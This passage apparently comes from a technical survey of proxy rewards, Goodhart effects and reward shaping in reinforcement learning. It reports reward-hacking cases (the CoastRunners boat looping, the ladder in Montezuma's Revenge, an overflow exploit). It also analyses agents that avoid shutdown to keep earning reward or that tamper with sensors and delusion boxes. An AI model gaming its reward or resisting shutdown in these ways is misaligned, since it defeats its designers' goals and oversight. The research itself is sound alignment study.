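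Preserving the true order of preference is also harder for a proxy when chance is involved. Wang and colleagues test for this order only among individual outputs. Suppose three outputs are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10. The proxy ranks the three outputs correctly, but it also ranks getting the middle output for sure, which scores 9, above a coin toss between the other two, which scores 5 on average. The true values are 1 and 5, so the coin toss is better.

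### Why restricting the policies rarely helps

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all policies that choose action probabilities from the current state, two Markov rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The proof makes no special assumption about how the environment works, so it applies to small environments as well as large ones.

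To simplify the argument, suppose the agent can also choose between two policies at random, with any probabilities, and follow the chosen one for the whole run. If the true and proxy rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every return in between. Suppose a third policy has the same true return as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy, but the same proxy return as a mixture with a 40% chance. The 50% mixture then has a lower true return than the third policy but a higher proxy return, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies identically.

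The proof needs more geometry without the initial coin toss, because a robot in a hallway that chooses a direction once and keeps to it behaves differently from one that chooses again at every step. But the result still holds for any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state both have volume, so the result still holds when we consider only one of these sets.

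When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can rank the policies differently from the true reward and still be unhackable. They construct one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies first have equal returns, before any pair has switched order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which holds only if the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a reward can favour one, the other or neither, so no useful proxy of this kind exists. The theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, so the designer still has to find it.

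The same paper extends the idea to world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Planning with a slightly wrong model can lead an agent to choose a worse policy even if its reward is exactly right. On any set of policies with volume, two models that rank the policies differently must put some pair in opposite orders, unless one model gives every policy the same return. But these reversals can be small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model is never off by more than one percentage point in any probability about the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and one policy cannot beat another by more than about 0.83 under the model while losing to it by more than 0.83 in the real environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the limit rises to about 50.

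*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for a proxy, and Skalse and colleagues largely agree. A pair of rewards is hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true one, even if training would never find the behaviour involved. Skalse and colleagues point out, for example, that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. To judge whether training is likely to make such a change, we need to know which policies it passes through.

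### A map of what the robot can do

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies this path using occupancy measures. A policy's expected return is linear in its occupancy measure, because it is the sum of each reward multiplied by its discounted weight. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, which is a polygon generalised to any number of dimensions. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy, and the polytope has at most |*S*|(|*A*| − 1) dimensions, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions.

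The robot that moves between a kitchen and a hall, switching on a red or a green light on each visit, has two states and two actions, so we can draw its polytope on paper. Let *x* be the total discounted weight of red lights in the kitchen, from 0 to 5.26, and let *y* be the same for the hall, from 0 to 4.74. The polytope is a rectangle. Its corners are the four policies that always use the same colour in a given room, and its centre is the policy that chooses the colour by coin toss on every visit.

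On this map, a Markov reward is a direction. The return rises fastest in that direction and stays the same at right angles to it. No direction has two opposite corners as its only highest points, so no Markov reward could express the wish for different colours in the two rooms. Hackability is so common because, if two rewards point in different directions, the robot can start from any point inside the rectangle and take a small step on the map that raises one return and lowers the other.

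The angle between the two directions measures how far the rewards disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. (Before measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of a reward that can't affect the ranking, such as a constant bonus.)

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Suppose the designer wants red lights in the kitchen, worth 2 each, and green lights in the hall, worth 1 each. The proxy mistakenly rewards red in both rooms, giving 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is about 53°. Training starts from a policy that picks red or green with equal probability, and always changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

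| Point on the path | Red in kitchen | Red in hall | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 7.63 | 7.63 |
| Edge of the rectangle | 100% | 78% | 14.21 | 11.58 |
| Highest proxy return | 100% | 100% | 15.26 | 10.53 |

At first, the robot uses more red in both rooms. The gain in the kitchen outweighs the loss in the hall, so the true return rises. Once every kitchen light is red, the path reaches the edge of the rectangle. The robot can then raise the proxy return only by using more red in the hall, which lowers the true return.

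Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case in the same way. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the path raises both returns. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn. They prove that the proxy return never rises faster after a turn than before it, so a turn can only widen the angle between the path and the proxy. The true return can fall only if this angle plus the angle between the two rewards exceeds 90°. On the second stretch in the example, the sum is 63° + 53° = 116°.

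The true reward can keep rising even when the angle is large. For example, a true reward of 2 for red in the kitchen and 11 for red in the hall is also 53° from the proxy, but it rises all the way to the end of the path.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grids, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to produce ten proxies. They computed policies that optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell.

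That percentage counts any fall, however small, and depends on how the rewards were generated. An algorithm with full knowledge of each environment computed the policies, so we can't infer from the result how often agents that learn by trial and error would show the same pattern. The falls tended to be larger when the angle was larger, with a correlation of 0.29. They were very slightly smaller for agents that discounted the future more, and the number of states made no significant difference.

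### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most *θ*, they can choose a stopping point that guarantees no loss of return under any true reward within that angle. Before each step, the designer divides the proxy return it would gain per unit of distance on the map by the fastest possible rate, which is the rate in the proxy's own direction. Training should stop when the next step would bring this ratio below sin *θ*.

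In the example, the threshold is sin 53°, or 0.8. The ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so training stops at the edge of the rectangle, where the true return is highest. If the designer knew the angle was at most 26°, the threshold would be 0.44, and training could safely continue to the end.

The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If the true reward gives 11 for red in the hall, stopping at the edge gives a true return of 51.1 instead of 62.6. Karwowski and colleagues found that early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between about 10% of the true reward in random environments and 44% on the grids with a cliff.

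A designer also has to estimate the angle, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer with an expensive way to check the true reward, such as expert judgement, could use it to improve the proxy whenever training stops under the rule, and then resume.

### When the largest scores are mostly errors

The angle summarises disagreement over the whole polytope, but strong optimisation selects the few policies with the highest proxy scores. A proxy that is accurate for nearly all policies can still be badly wrong about those few.

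Suppose there are 100,000 candidate policies, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The proxy score equals the true value for all but 100 policies, chosen at random, whose scores are 20 too high because of a fault. The correlation between the proxy and the true value is about 0.98. Choosing the top 10% by proxy score raises the average true value from 5 to about 9.5, and choosing the top 1% gives about the same. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of the faulty cases, so choosing it gives an average true value of 5, the same as choosing at random.

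*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses this effect with the equation *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the proxy score, *G* is the true value and *ξ* is the error. In most of its results, the error is independent of the true value. The effect of strong selection depends on the tails of the distributions of *G* and *ξ*, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, whereas large values are much more common in a power law, which is said to have a heavy tail.

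| True value | Error | Effect of selecting more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, though its correlation with the proxy slowly approaches zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Proxy becomes an almost perfect guide |

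If the true value and the proxy's error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that the correlation between the proxy and the true value eventually becomes negative. Their formula supports this only if the exponents differ by more than 1. With a smaller difference, the correlation stays positive and the expected true value keeps growing, so a slightly heavier tail doesn't make selection harmful.

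As a rough guide, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the candidates, where *ρ* is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is far too strict in some cases. In one of their examples with two power laws, it allows selecting one candidate in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in four million.

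The outcome can be much worse if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value. As selection becomes stronger, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it shows how one wrong assumption can lead to a large error when an algorithm affects its users.

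In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from such results that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true objective for a general-purpose AI system. They regard harm as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation, although they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions.

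The error isn't necessarily heavy-tailed just because its tail is unknown. Even without writing down its true objective, a company can learn something about the error by comparing the proxy scores with experts' judgements of a few hundred conversations. But this works least well for rare errors. A sample of 300 would probably miss a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand, while strong selection on the proxy would pick out conversations that have it.

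### When the objective scores histories

The results on hackability and early stopping assume Markov rewards in finite environments. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume only that each candidate has a true value and a proxy score, so their results also apply when both objectives score whole histories.

Much of the geometry also applies to utilities over histories. A policy's expected value under such a utility *u* is the sum of P(*h* | *π*) × *u*(*h*) over all histories *h*. This is linear in the probabilities of the histories, just as a Markov return is linear in the occupancy measure. The argument about mixing the best and worst policies uses only this linearity. So if an agent can remember its history and toss a coin at the start, two utilities over histories are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically.

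If the robot with the coloured lights makes ten visits, it can produce 1,024 sequences of lights. The possible probability distributions over these sequences form a polytope with 1,024 corners and 1,023 dimensions, while the map for Markov rewards is still a rectangle.

Many behaviours correspond to the same point in that rectangle. Suppose the designer wants each light to differ from the one before. One robot picks its first colour at random and then alternates, making 9 changes. Another tosses a coin on every visit and makes 4.5 changes on average. A third picks a colour at random and never changes it. All three have an even chance of using red in each room, so every Markov reward based on the room and the light gives them the same expected return. If the proxy gives slightly more reward for red than for green, it ranks a robot that always uses red above the one that alternates.

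A proxy that scores histories can match the true objective exactly by counting the changes. Scoring histories therefore allows closer agreement than scoring states, but also more kinds of disagreement. For a Markov reward, the designer has to get only two values right, that of red relative to green in each room. An arbitrary utility over histories has 1,023 such differences. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are usually within 4° of a right angle, so a proxy that is mostly guesswork would give almost no guidance. A simple rule such as "count the changes" avoids this problem by fixing all 1,024 values at once.

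A utility over histories also gives the optimiser more options. The best policy picks one of 1,024 sequences, whereas under a Markov reward at least one of the rectangle's four corners is always optimal. If the designer estimates the value of each sequence separately, with independent errors, the designer has probably overestimated the sequence with the highest estimate, and heavy-tailed errors make the overestimate larger.

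## Proxies that pay for steps towards a goal

Some errors in a proxy aren't random. Designers often reward steps towards a goal that they don't want for their own sake, because an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach a distant goal by chance. If a robot has to make a hundred correct turns before it gets any reward, it learns almost nothing from random attempts, but it can learn from a reward for each correct turn. Researchers call this practice reward shaping.

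Rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal risks letting it keep collecting rewards without getting closer to the goal. Whether this is possible depends on exactly what earns the reward.

### Being there, arriving and net progress

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to the top of a hill, and the designer wants to reward it for reaching a bench halfway up. The designer could give it 1 for every step it spends at the bench, or 1 for every arrival there. The designer could also reward net progress, with 1 for reaching the bench from below and −1 for going back down. The table shows how much more the robot can earn in the ten steps after it first reaches the bench, without getting any closer to the top.

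| What earns the reward | Waiting at the bench | Repeatedly stepping down and returning |
|---|---|---|
| Being at the bench | 10 | 5 |
| Arriving at the bench | 0 | 5 |
| Net progress | 0 | 0 |

In an early real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Later papers often say that it circled the goal. If such an agent received one point for each metre it moved closer to a distant goal, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres would give it about 60 points and return the bicycle to where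 it started.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, although the targets were part of the game's own scoring.

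The remaining case is hypothetical. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn in *Artificial Intelligence* that an agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up might bring in a load of dirt each morning to clean. If the designer deducts the dirt the agent brings in, the agent's total score is the dirt on the floor at the start minus the dirt at the end, so bringing in dirt earns it nothing. Russell and Norvig would prefer to measure how clean the floor is, but they admit that weighing the dirt is easier.

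A reward given at each step when the floor is clean is also a reward for being in a state, like the points for waiting at the bench. It does no harm because the designer wants a clean floor, whereas waiting at the bench is useful only if the robot eventually leaves it.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the idea of net progress into a general method. The designer chooses a potential Φ(*s*), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. Each move from *s* to *s*′ then earns its original reward plus

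*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Klassen illustrates the method with an undiscounted task in which an agent moves along four positions in a row to reach a goal beyond the last one. Each step forward or back has a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, so the agent always gains by doing it once more before finishing. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, a step forward from one position to the next still earns an extra 3, but a step back loses an extra 3. Going forward and back then loses 2, as it did originally, and every run from the first position to the goal earns exactly 9 more than it did originally.

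The factor *γ* in the formula is necessary when the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, then back again. If it received the plain difference in potential, it would get 10 and then −10, but the −10 would be discounted to −9, leaving a net gain of 1 for each loop. Under the formula, it gets 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and then 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is again discounted to −9, so the net gain is zero.

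The same cancellation works for any sequence of states. Over *n* steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σ *γ*ᵗ [*γ*Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)] = *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀),

because the potentials in between cancel, as they do without discounting. If the run never ends and *γ* is below 1, the term *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the policies keep their order. This applies to imperfect policies as well as optimal ones, which makes the original reward and the shaped reward an unhackable pair.

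If episodes end, the leftover term can change which ending is worth more. Suppose a run without discounting can end either at the goal, with a reward of 5 and a potential of 0, or in a dead end, with no reward but a potential of 10. After shaping, the dead end is worth 5 more than the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. The agent then loses whatever it gained on the way when it enters the dead end.

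Ng and colleagues also prove that the form is necessary in one sense. Any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. So a bonus for arriving at the bench is not always harmful, but the designer needs facts about the particular hill to show that it is safe.

Even an inaccurate potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, though a misleading one can slow learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the agent can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2024 paper, recounts Eric Wiewiora's result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner well-chosen starting values. This helps explain why shaping can speed up learning without changing the best final behaviour.

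Many current methods also revise the guidance while the agent learns. The basic guarantee allows the potential to change over time, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asks when the guarantee still holds under modern training techniques, such as reusing stored experience. For example, stored rewards based on an old potential may no longer cancel with new ones based on its replacement. Bahrpeyma also considers it unresolved how the speed of revision relates to the stability of learning.

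Shaping with potentials can't remove an unwanted incentive, for the same reason that it can't introduce one. If the original reward gives an optimal agent reason to avoid shutdown, the shaped reward does too.

### Mistaking means for ends

A designer can also reward progress without knowing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that mix the reward for a state with its value, which includes the rewards that the state makes possible later. They show that such a proxy can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though, like helpful shaping, it rewards the agent for being in states that people consider promising.

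In their example, an agent moves between three states, like a robot prospecting for gold. While the robot searches, it gets no reward, and at each step it has a small probability *ε* of finding a promising site. Each step of digging gives a reward of −1. The robot can keep digging or move on to collect the gold, which gives a reward of *M*, and then it must search again. The designer wants the highest average reward over unlimited time.

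The best policy is to go round the full cycle. An average cycle consists of 1/*ε* steps of searching, one of digging and one of collecting gold, so the average reward is

*ε*(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2*ε*).

With *M* = 20 and *ε* = 0.01, this is about 0.19. A robot that keeps digging and never collects the gold averages −1, the lowest value any policy can have.

Suppose the proxy gives the correct rewards for searching and gold but gives 1 for each step of digging. Repeating the cycle gives an average proxy reward of (0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 20)/1.02, or about 0.21, per step. Digging forever gives an average of 1, so it is optimal under the proxy. The reward for gold is 20 times the reward for digging, but the robot can dig at every step and can collect gold only about once in 102 steps.

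The same proxy does no harm if promising sites are easier to find:

| | *ε* = 0.01 | *ε* = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy average, going round the cycle | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Proxy average, digging for ever | 1 | 1 |
| True average of the policy that is best under the proxy | −1 | 1.12 |

With *M* = 20 and a proxy reward of 1 for digging, the change happens at *ε* = 1/19. A designer could therefore test this proxy in an environment with plenty of gold, see the robot behave perfectly, and then get the worst possible result from an optimal robot where gold is scarce.

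Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. Let *r* be the true reward and *V*\* the relative value of each state, which is the total by which an optimal agent's future rewards exceed the best long-run average. A proxy *r̂* conflates the two if

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − *β*)*r* + *βV*\*

for some positive number *c*, some constant *k* and some *β* above 0 and up to 1. Neither *c* nor *k* affects which policies are best. The number *β* is the degree of conflation, and at *β* = 1 the proxy treats value entirely as reward.

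With *ε* = 0.01, digging has a reward of −1 but a high value. A robot that is digging can earn −1 + 20 = 19 and be back at searching within two steps. Subtracting the 0.19 per step it could expect anyway leaves digging worth about 18.6 more than searching. The gap between reward and value is so large that a little conflation raises the proxy reward for digging considerably. The proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.10, and a *β* of about 0.06 would be enough to make endless digging optimal.

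The main theorem generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and *ε* is small enough, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof uses *M* > 9/*β*² and *ε* < *β*/3, which for *β* = 0.10 means a reward for gold above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the robot above fails with a reward of 20. No policy can spend much time collecting gold, so the set of achievable occupancy measures is almost flat in that direction, and tilting the reward slightly makes a different corner optimal.

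The theorem covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and high-value states with below-average reward are easy to revisit. They leave a more general theorem to future work and acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

### Why people's choices produce such rewards

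Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. They may prefer the taste, or they may dislike vegetables and eat them for their health. An assistant that can't tell the difference may cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues show how a standard method of learning rewards makes this mistake. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method fits rewards that would explain their choices, on the assumption that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. But a person watching may also consider what is likely to happen next. Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step, with one ending in *s* and the other in *s*′. If the person takes the future into account, they choose the clip that ends in *s* with probability

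*σ*(*V*\*(*s*) − *V*\*(*s*′)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. The learning method assumes that this probability is *σ*(*r̂*(*s*) − *r̂*(*s*′)). The two expressions agree only if the learned rewards differ by exactly as much as the values do. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the method therefore learns the values and treats them as rewards.

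For the gold robot with *ε* = 0.01, the learned reward is 0 for searching, about 18.6 for digging and about 19.8 for gold, up to a constant. The robot therefore digs forever, earning about 18.6 per step, instead of going round the cycle, which earns about 0.38 per step. Raising *ε* to 1/15 doesn't prevent the failure this time. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help either, because the method already fits the data perfectly and the error is in its assumption about why people choose as they do. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

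A small change in what the method learns would make the result harmless. Suppose the robot gets its true reward plus the *change* in value at each step, which is potential-based shaping with *V*\* as the potential. Going round the cycle, it then gets about 0.19 per step on average while searching, −1 + 1.19 = 0.19 for digging and 20 − 19.81 = 0.19 for gold. Digging for another step doesn't change the value, so the robot gets only −1. Information about which states are promising is therefore useful for rewarding net progress, even though using it to reward the robot for being in a state is disastrous.

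According to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and others made a closely related point in 2024 about learned rewards that measure how good an action is compared with the best available one. Exact rewards of this kind leave the optimal policies unchanged. But agents that maximised approximate, learned versions did poorly in a set of test environments, so the cancellation may be fragile in practice.

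An agent trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge* did something like endless digging. Marklund and colleagues describe the 2018 experiment, in which Borja Ibarz and others trained agents on rewards learned from people's judgements. In the game, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent can earn the reward for completing the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can return to the top of the ladder any number of times. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

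This is evidence about trained agents, and it has both features that make conflation dangerous. But it doesn't establish that the learned reward had the exact form in the theorem, because a learned reward can be wrong for other reasons. In another game, *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the reward model also rewarded almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues regard that as a separate fault.

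The ladder also complicates one of the remedies OpenAI proposed after the boat race. Its researchers thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. A person who saw the boat circling might well have marked it down. But a person who compares only short clips may prefer a boat heading for a target to one that isn't, and the learned reward can then have the same fault as the game's score.

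### Paying only once

Rewarding a step towards the goal only the first time also removes the loop. As in the vase example, the state then needs a memory variable. Suppose the gold robot gets a proxy reward of 1 for its first step of digging and the true reward of −1 for every later one. A single reward doesn't affect an average over unlimited time, so digging forever has a proxy average of −1, while going round the cycle has an average of 0.19 and is optimal again.

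The reward then helps the robot only on its first trip. To make it help on every trip, the designer can have the memory reset when the robot collects the gold. Going round the cycle now has an average proxy reward of 0.21, and digging for ever still has an average of −1.

It matters when a one-time reward becomes available again. Each of the boat's targets also gave a reward only once, until it reappeared. Because the targets reappeared whether or not the boat made progress, the agent could keep collecting rewards by timing its circles. If they had reappeared only after each completed lap, circling in the lagoon would have given the agent almost no reward.

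Rewarding each step only once prevents endless loops, but can still change which policy is best. Suppose the robot on the hill has time either to deliver the parcel, for a reward of 5, or to visit three benches on another path, for a reward of 2 each on the first visit. It will visit the benches, because their rewards add up to 6. *ELLA* (2021), a method that gives agents a bonus for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one, partly addresses this. It gives the bonus for each simple instruction at most once per episode, then subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful run, so all successful runs have the same return as they would without bonuses. Failed runs keep their bonuses, because otherwise the agent would learn nothing from partial progress. The designer still has to keep the bonuses small enough that a failed run can't have a higher return than a successful one.

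A potential can make even rewards for first visits cancel fully. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the whole history of visited states and argues that this doesn't change the optimal behaviour. For example, let the potential be 0 until the robot first reaches the bench, 1 from then on, and 0 again when the run ends. The robot earns *γ* on reaching the bench, loses 1 − *γ* at each later step, and loses 1 when the run ends. With discounting, these amounts cancel exactly. The robot therefore gains nothing by returning to the bench, or by reaching it and then giving up.

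Ng and colleagues had already used memory in one of their experiments, where an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. As Klassen explains, the state included the flags collected so far, and the potential increased with each one. The agent couldn't put a flag back and collect it again.

### When the goal is shutdown

Rewards for intermediate steps can make an agent avoid shutdown even when shutdown is the goal. Marklund and colleagues suggest that if people want an agent to shut down, they will also value steps that lead to it. If a proxy treats this value as reward, the agent is rewarded for taking those steps and may stay on to collect more reward.

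Suppose a robot should save its records and then switch itself off. The proxy gives a reward of 20 for switching off, which ends the run, and 1 each time the robot saves its records. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the robot never switches off. It would switch off at once if the discount factor were below 0.95, or if it received 20 for every step it spent off. Rewarding only the first save would also remove the problem. The example is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues don't report a trained agent that behaves this way.

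They contrast this with instrumental convergence, where staying on is only a means. In their version, they write, the agent treats self-preservation as an end in itself. That isn't quite right for the robot above, because the proxy rewards saving the records, not being on. Saving the records was supposed to be a means of shutting down safely, but it has become an end. Staying on is still only a means, though now to a goal the designer never had.

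The difference affects how a designer can fix the problem. The robot that keeps saving its records has a faulty term in its reward, which the designer can remove or give only once. The lamp robot that gets a reward for each red step also has reason to stay on, but its reward may contain no mistake. Correcting the reward for an intermediate step towards the goal won't help, because there is no such reward.

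## Proxies computed from a record of the world

Even a reward for exactly the right thing has to come from a measurement. A designer who wants a red lamp might point a camera at it and have a program count the steps at which the camera shows red. The proxy then depends on a record of the world, which in other cases might be a log or a test result. The robot can raise its score by turning the lamp red or by putting a red filter over the lens.

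### An incentive shared by many proxies

Suppose the camera can show four colours, although the lamp can only be red or green. Over three presses, a robot that leaves the camera alone can produce 2³ = 8 records, while one that controls the camera can produce 4³ = 64, including those eight. The second robot can do at least as well as the first, whatever value the proxy gives to each record. If the 64 values are independent random draws, there is a 56/64, or 7/8, probability that only the second robot can produce the best record.

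The robot therefore has an instrumental incentive to control the record, just as it has one to stay on. Controlling the record can help even a robot that is rewarded for red readings and could get an all-red record without tampering. If the red button sometimes fails, the filter produces red readings more reliably than the lamp does. The incentive disappears only when the robot can get the best record just as reliably and easily by doing the job.

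An agent can also exploit a fault in the record that it did not create. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts a case that Robert Feldt reported in 1998. An evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft got a perfect score by producing a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and came out as zero.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study the extreme case, where an agent has complete control over what it observes. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program *d* for the box. If the world sends the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

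They consider four agents with unlimited computing power, which differ in what they value:

| Agent | What its utility depends on | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in the latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | The observation history | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
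| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicted the latest observation from its history | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its action-observation history was beforehand | Avoids constant use of the box |

The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, where the maximum is 1. Ring and Orseau's argument implies that it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − 0.5), or about 67%, to the box's existence. Their goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability above 1/128 is enough for this agent to use the box.

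The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It learns little about anything outside the box from observations it programmed itself. This is not a general solution, because a designer who wants a red lamp has no use for an agent that only wants to learn.

Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments. They also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Once the box supplies the maximum reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only by losing the program that operates the box. A lamp robot in this position would gain nothing from a red lamp, but it would still have reason to avoid being switched off.

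### Valuing an inferred world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent's utility should depend on the state of the world as the agent infers it. The agent first looks for the model *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, with shorter models starting out as more probable. It then averages the utility over the hidden states *z* that the model considers possible:

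*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*).

Formally, this is a utility over action-observation histories, even though the designer describes it in terms of the world's state. The history has to include actions because a robot with only its observations couldn't tell a red lamp from a green one behind a red filter. A robot that remembers fitting the filter knows that the camera will show red whatever the lamp does, so a red reading doesn't change its estimate of the lamp's colour.

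In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 each time it bets correctly on the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be sure of three bets in four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box to fake its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so the optimal agent leaves the box off.

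The agent has to learn during training that the box and the world are separate. It can learn this by switching the box on for a step or two and then off again. The observations return to the value they had before, so something outside the box must have stored it.

Here, the agent has a reason to avoid the box because it needs information to place its bets. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. Real observations then have no extra value, but neither do fake ones, so the agent still has no incentive to use the box.

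If the agent infers the world, the designer has a different problem, which is how to specify the right thing in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard imagines a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy". The agent has to match this description to something in its model, and it may find no match or several. A designer of the lamp robot might describe the lamp as whatever makes the camera show red. That works until the robot encounters a filter, which also fits the description. If the robot never saw a filter in training, it can't tell from its history whether the designer meant the lamp or the filter.

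The model also has to be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but argues that an inaccurate model causes simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about gross errors, but it is less reassuring about an agent that models nearly everything correctly and is wrong only about the thing its utility depends on.

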